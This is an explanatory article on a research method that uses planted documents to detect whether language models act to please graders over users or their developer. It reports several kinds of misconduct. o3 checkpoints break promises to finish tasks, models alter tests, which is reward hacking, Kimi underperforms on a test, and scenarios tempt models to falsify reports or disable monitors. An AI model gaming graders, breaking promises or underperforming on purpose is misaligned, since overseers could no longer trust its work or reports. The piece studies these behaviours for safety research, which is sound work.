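where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)), the logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a gap near zero means that it favours neither party.

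The team also used this method on a more important choice than quotation marks. To finish one coding task, the model needs a restricted editing tool, but a supervisor grants access only if the model promises never to use it. The model can keep its promise and report that it can't finish, or break the promise and complete the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

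| o3 checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference in rates | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | −0.41 − (−1.15) ≈ 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 1.90 − (−2.31) ≈ 4.2 |

Believing that the grader rewards completion multiplies the late checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise by about 68 (e^4.2) and roughly doubles the early checkpoint's odds. With about 300 runs per condition, the range from sampling error alone is about 0.4 to 1.1 for the early checkpoint's gap in log-odds, so it was probably sensitive to the grader too.

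Log-odds make it possible to compare behaviours that start from different rates. A model that already uses double quotes 98% of the time, for example, can't increase its use by 16 points. But log-odds magnify small changes near 0% and 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% gives a gap of 0.70, almost as large as the early checkpoint's. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis of the style experiments with plain differences in rates and found the same trend.

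The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards completion. Nearly all of the gap between the two copies therefore comes from the one that became much more honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The simplest explanation is that the late checkpoint already behaved as though completion mattered most. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises well below the original rate, probably because both discuss honesty at length.

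A second task tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report, and the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

### Models trained to please a known party

Nobody knows in advance whom a new model is trying to please, so Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose target they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly released OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In each version's training examples, the parties stated conflicting preferences and the model followed its target's.

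On short Python tasks, every version most often followed the preferences of the party it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version used list comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them than when users did. The versions trained to please the grader or the leadership also gave the expected results on three sets of more complicated coding tasks.

The user-pleasing version, however, sided slightly with the grader on average on those three sets, despite its training. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, so the training had to overcome that tendency, and earlier user-pleasing versions had often reasoned that OpenAI's policies outrank a user's wishes. This version was also the least thoroughly trained of the three. Before reading any documents, it named users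 as its target in 82% of answers, while the others named theirs in 94% and 99%. It still favoured users more than the original model did on all four sets of tasks.

Those explanations are reasonable, and the movement towards users suggests that the method detects some of the change. But it has been least reliable for users, the readers who matter most in the debate over sycophancy. If the method found no sensitivity to what users reward in an ordinary chat model, it might simply have missed it.

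### What reinforcement learning changed

For the main experiment, the team applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. They measured the style of the copies' code in 14 kinds of task, from short exercises to scenarios that tempted the model to disable a monitor.

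Averaged over the 14 tasks, the gap in the grader's favour rose between the early and late checkpoints, whether the opposing party was users, leadership or European Union law. Gaps in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. If the model had simply become better at absorbing documents, it should have become more sensitive to every party. The rise was clear on the short Python tasks and the promise task, but the gap between grader and users probably shrank on a set of coding tasks with ethical dilemmas.

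Learning to reward hack, or earn reward by cheating on a task instead of doing it, had a larger effect. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, on coding tasks scored by automatic tests, and both learned to alter the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared how often these models and the originals wrote list comprehensions in short Python tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so a narrow habit of altering them wouldn't explain why the models also changed their coding style to suit the grader.

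The result for Kimi is less certain. Each rate comes from a single round of document training, and when the team repeated one round five times with a smaller model, the rates varied by up to 6 points. Against users alone, Kimi's gap rose only from 0 to 7 points. The documents also described OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company.

### A rule about graders or a forecast of their verdict

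These results are strong evidence against a fixed association between coding tasks and a style of code. The paired copies came from the same model and worked on the same tasks, but they behaved differently because they had learned different things about who preferred what. Nobody had rewarded them for acting on that information. What the late o3 checkpoint learned in reinforcement learning therefore included a way for new information about graders to affect its behaviour.

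A model could also produce a large gap by simply writing in whatever style it believes graders prefer. It would switch styles between the two sets of documents without estimating how a grader would score either version. The validation shows this, because the three versions of gpt-oss-120b had learned from examples of following a party's stated preference, and they produced large gaps. We therefore can't tell from a large gap whether a model is following such a rule or forecasting the grader's reaction.

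Part of the difficulty is that a grader's preference is hard to distinguish from its reaction. The poet can want frankness and still punish it, but an automatic grader "prefers" double quotes only in that it scores them higher.

One published transcript from the promise task shows something closer to a forecast. The late checkpoint considered admitting that it couldn't finish the task, then wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?" It reasoned that the grader would run tests, the tests would fail, and the grader would therefore fail the answer. It then made the promise and broke it. The model rejected an action after predicting the grader's verdict on it, and the prediction drew on knowledge of how graders work as well as what they like. But the researchers chose the transcript as an illustration, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be the actual cause of its choice.

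*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the same team, proposes changing models' beliefs about the consequences of pleasing or displeasing a grader, such as whether the grader has power over what the model can later achieve. In the notation used earlier, this changes V, the value of a verdict, without changing the grader's preference. If a model stopped trying to please graders it believed to be powerless, a simple rule based on the grader's preference couldn't explain the change. If it kept trying to please them, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might still be predicting verdicts and valuing good ones for their own sake.

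### Whether the model remembers both sides

The contrast works only if the model takes both parties' preferences into account, and its recall of the documents was uneven. When asked what European Union law preferred, the leadership-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b answered correctly only 27% of the time. After training on the European Union documents alone, the model answered correctly every time, so it could learn the documents, and the competing belief had interfered with its answers. In some wrong answers, the model correctly recalled what both parties preferred and then gave the leadership's preference anyway.

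The o3 checkpoints answered direct questions about both parties well. But while they were writing code, their reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, which almost never came up. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled the grader's preference for single quotes but not the leadership's preference for double quotes. A model that doesn't recall the leadership's preference isn't knowingly choosing the grader over its developer. It might even assume that the leadership also wants single quotes, which is the belief transfer that the conflict was supposed to prevent.

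Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents more often, so the growing gap could partly reflect better recall. Højmark and colleagues checked this by keeping only the runs in which the model's reasoning correctly recalled a party's preference and confused none. The gap still very probably grew in all three comparisons with the grader. But on each of the ten tasks they had added to their original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs, and on several tasks it kept none. The check makes it unlikely that recall explains the whole increase, but it doesn't show how much recall contributed.

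Uneven recall may also be part of what the method is meant to measure, since a model that has learned to care about graders would probably recall them more readily. But an association between coding and graders would have the same effect.

### What else the documents might change

Finetuning a model on documents may change more than its beliefs. After training on the documents, Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b altered the test file in 2% of runs, no more often than the unmodified model. But it cheated more in another way, writing code that passed an impossible test 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the unmodified model. The team didn't compare the models before and after document training on a broad range of unrelated prompts, which would show how common such side effects are.

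A model can also draw the wrong lesson. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that its developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored well on a test, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. It sometimes underperformed, but because it believed that its abilities had already been removed and that it was no longer clever enough to do well.

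A model may be able to recite a belief that has little influence on its behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), training on about 56,000 documents that framed reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not stop Llama 3.3 70B from becoming more broadly misaligned when it learned to hack. Null results are therefore hard to interpret, particularly since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably.

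Models disbelieving the planted information seems to be a smaller problem for now. The team searched about 80,000 transcripts for signs that a model suspected the information was fake, and found one. But a model could have doubts without writing them down, and more capable models may notice the deception more often.

### How far the results reach

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training and all came from one training run, so the released o3 may behave differently. But the original gpt-oss-120b also favoured the grader, so the tendency isn't confined to unreleased checkpoints. The tasks were mostly short pieces of programming, where automatic scoring is common and models have had ample opportunity to learn about it.

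Models may behave differently in conversation. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model could follow simple habits that satisfy users in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. The "users" in their documents were also the worldwide community of programmers, with a shared taste in code, so nothing in the experiment depended on how the person in the conversation would feel about a reply. A model could therefore be very sensitive to graders and still agree with a user's false belief for the reasons suggested by the audience-removal test, which found similar agreement when the user would never see the answer.

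### Applying the method to a user's approval

Højmark and colleagues note that their method could measure other dispositions. To study approval with it, an experimenter would need readers whose wishes and reactions differ, which happens more naturally with people than with graders.

Suppose the documents describe two invented online writing groups, Alder and Birch. Members of both sincerely want frank reviews, keep them and use them to revise. But Alder's members feel stung by frank reviews and rate them low, while Birch's members rate them high. The documents all state that the model's developer wants frank reviews for everyone. A second copy of the model is given the same documents with the group names swapped. Someone then shows each copy a mediocre poem, mentions belonging to Alder or Birch, and asks for its opinion.

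The developer is a better opposing party than a literary critic because a critic's opinion would be evidence about the poem, and Shapira and colleagues found that models often follow credible sources over users. The developer's wish is not evidence of this particular poem's quality. Using the developer also rules out the explanation that the model praised the poem to do what its developer wanted.

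To measure the result, a judge who doesn't know the group could record whether each review leaves out the poem's worst fault. Let R be the share of reviews for Alder members that do. The gap is then

Δ = logit R(Alder punishes frankness) − logit R(Birch punishes frankness)

and the experimenter would calculate it for Birch members in the same way and average the two. Only the group's name would differ between matched prompts, much as Bhalla and Gligorić vary only the user's stance in their sycophancy score. With 300 reviews per condition and rates near 50%, the standard error for one group would be about 0.16, so a true gap of 0.5 would usually be detectable. The experimenter should still train several copies, because results also vary from one round of document training to the next.

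The documents might teach the model to associate the name Alder with praise, so the experiment also needs a condition in which the model learns that the member will never see or hear about the review.

| What determines the review | Member of the group that punishes frankness | Member of the group that rewards frankness | Member will never see the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association from ordinary training | Same treatment as the other group | Same treatment as the other group | No difference between groups |
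| Association learned from the documents | Fault left out more often | Fault mentioned more often | Difference between groups remains |
| Preference-based rule | Frank | Frank | Frank for both groups |
| Consultation of predicted approval | Fault left out more often | Fault mentioned more often | Difference between groups disappears |

Only consultation predicts a difference that depends on whether the member will read the review. As in the poet's case, this prediction assumes the model accepts that members really want frankness. The experimenter should therefore ask the model what each group wants and how that group would rate each review. The answers would also show whether the model had learned what the documents say. As a positive control, the experimenter could tell the model to get the highest rating it can, which should make its reviews for the two groups differ.

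The method would need better validation for users. Researchers could train one model to follow what people say they want and another to maximise their ratings, then check that only the second treats the two groups differently. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* recommends training the disposition into a model's weights first and adding the documents in a separate step, so that the documents are less likely to overwrite it. The follow-up also calls for models whose disposition can be made stronger or weaker. Researchers could train a series of models to maximise ratings in none, a quarter, half or all of their examples. The gap between the two groups should grow steadily across the series, and the results would show how strong a concern for approval has to be before the test can detect it.
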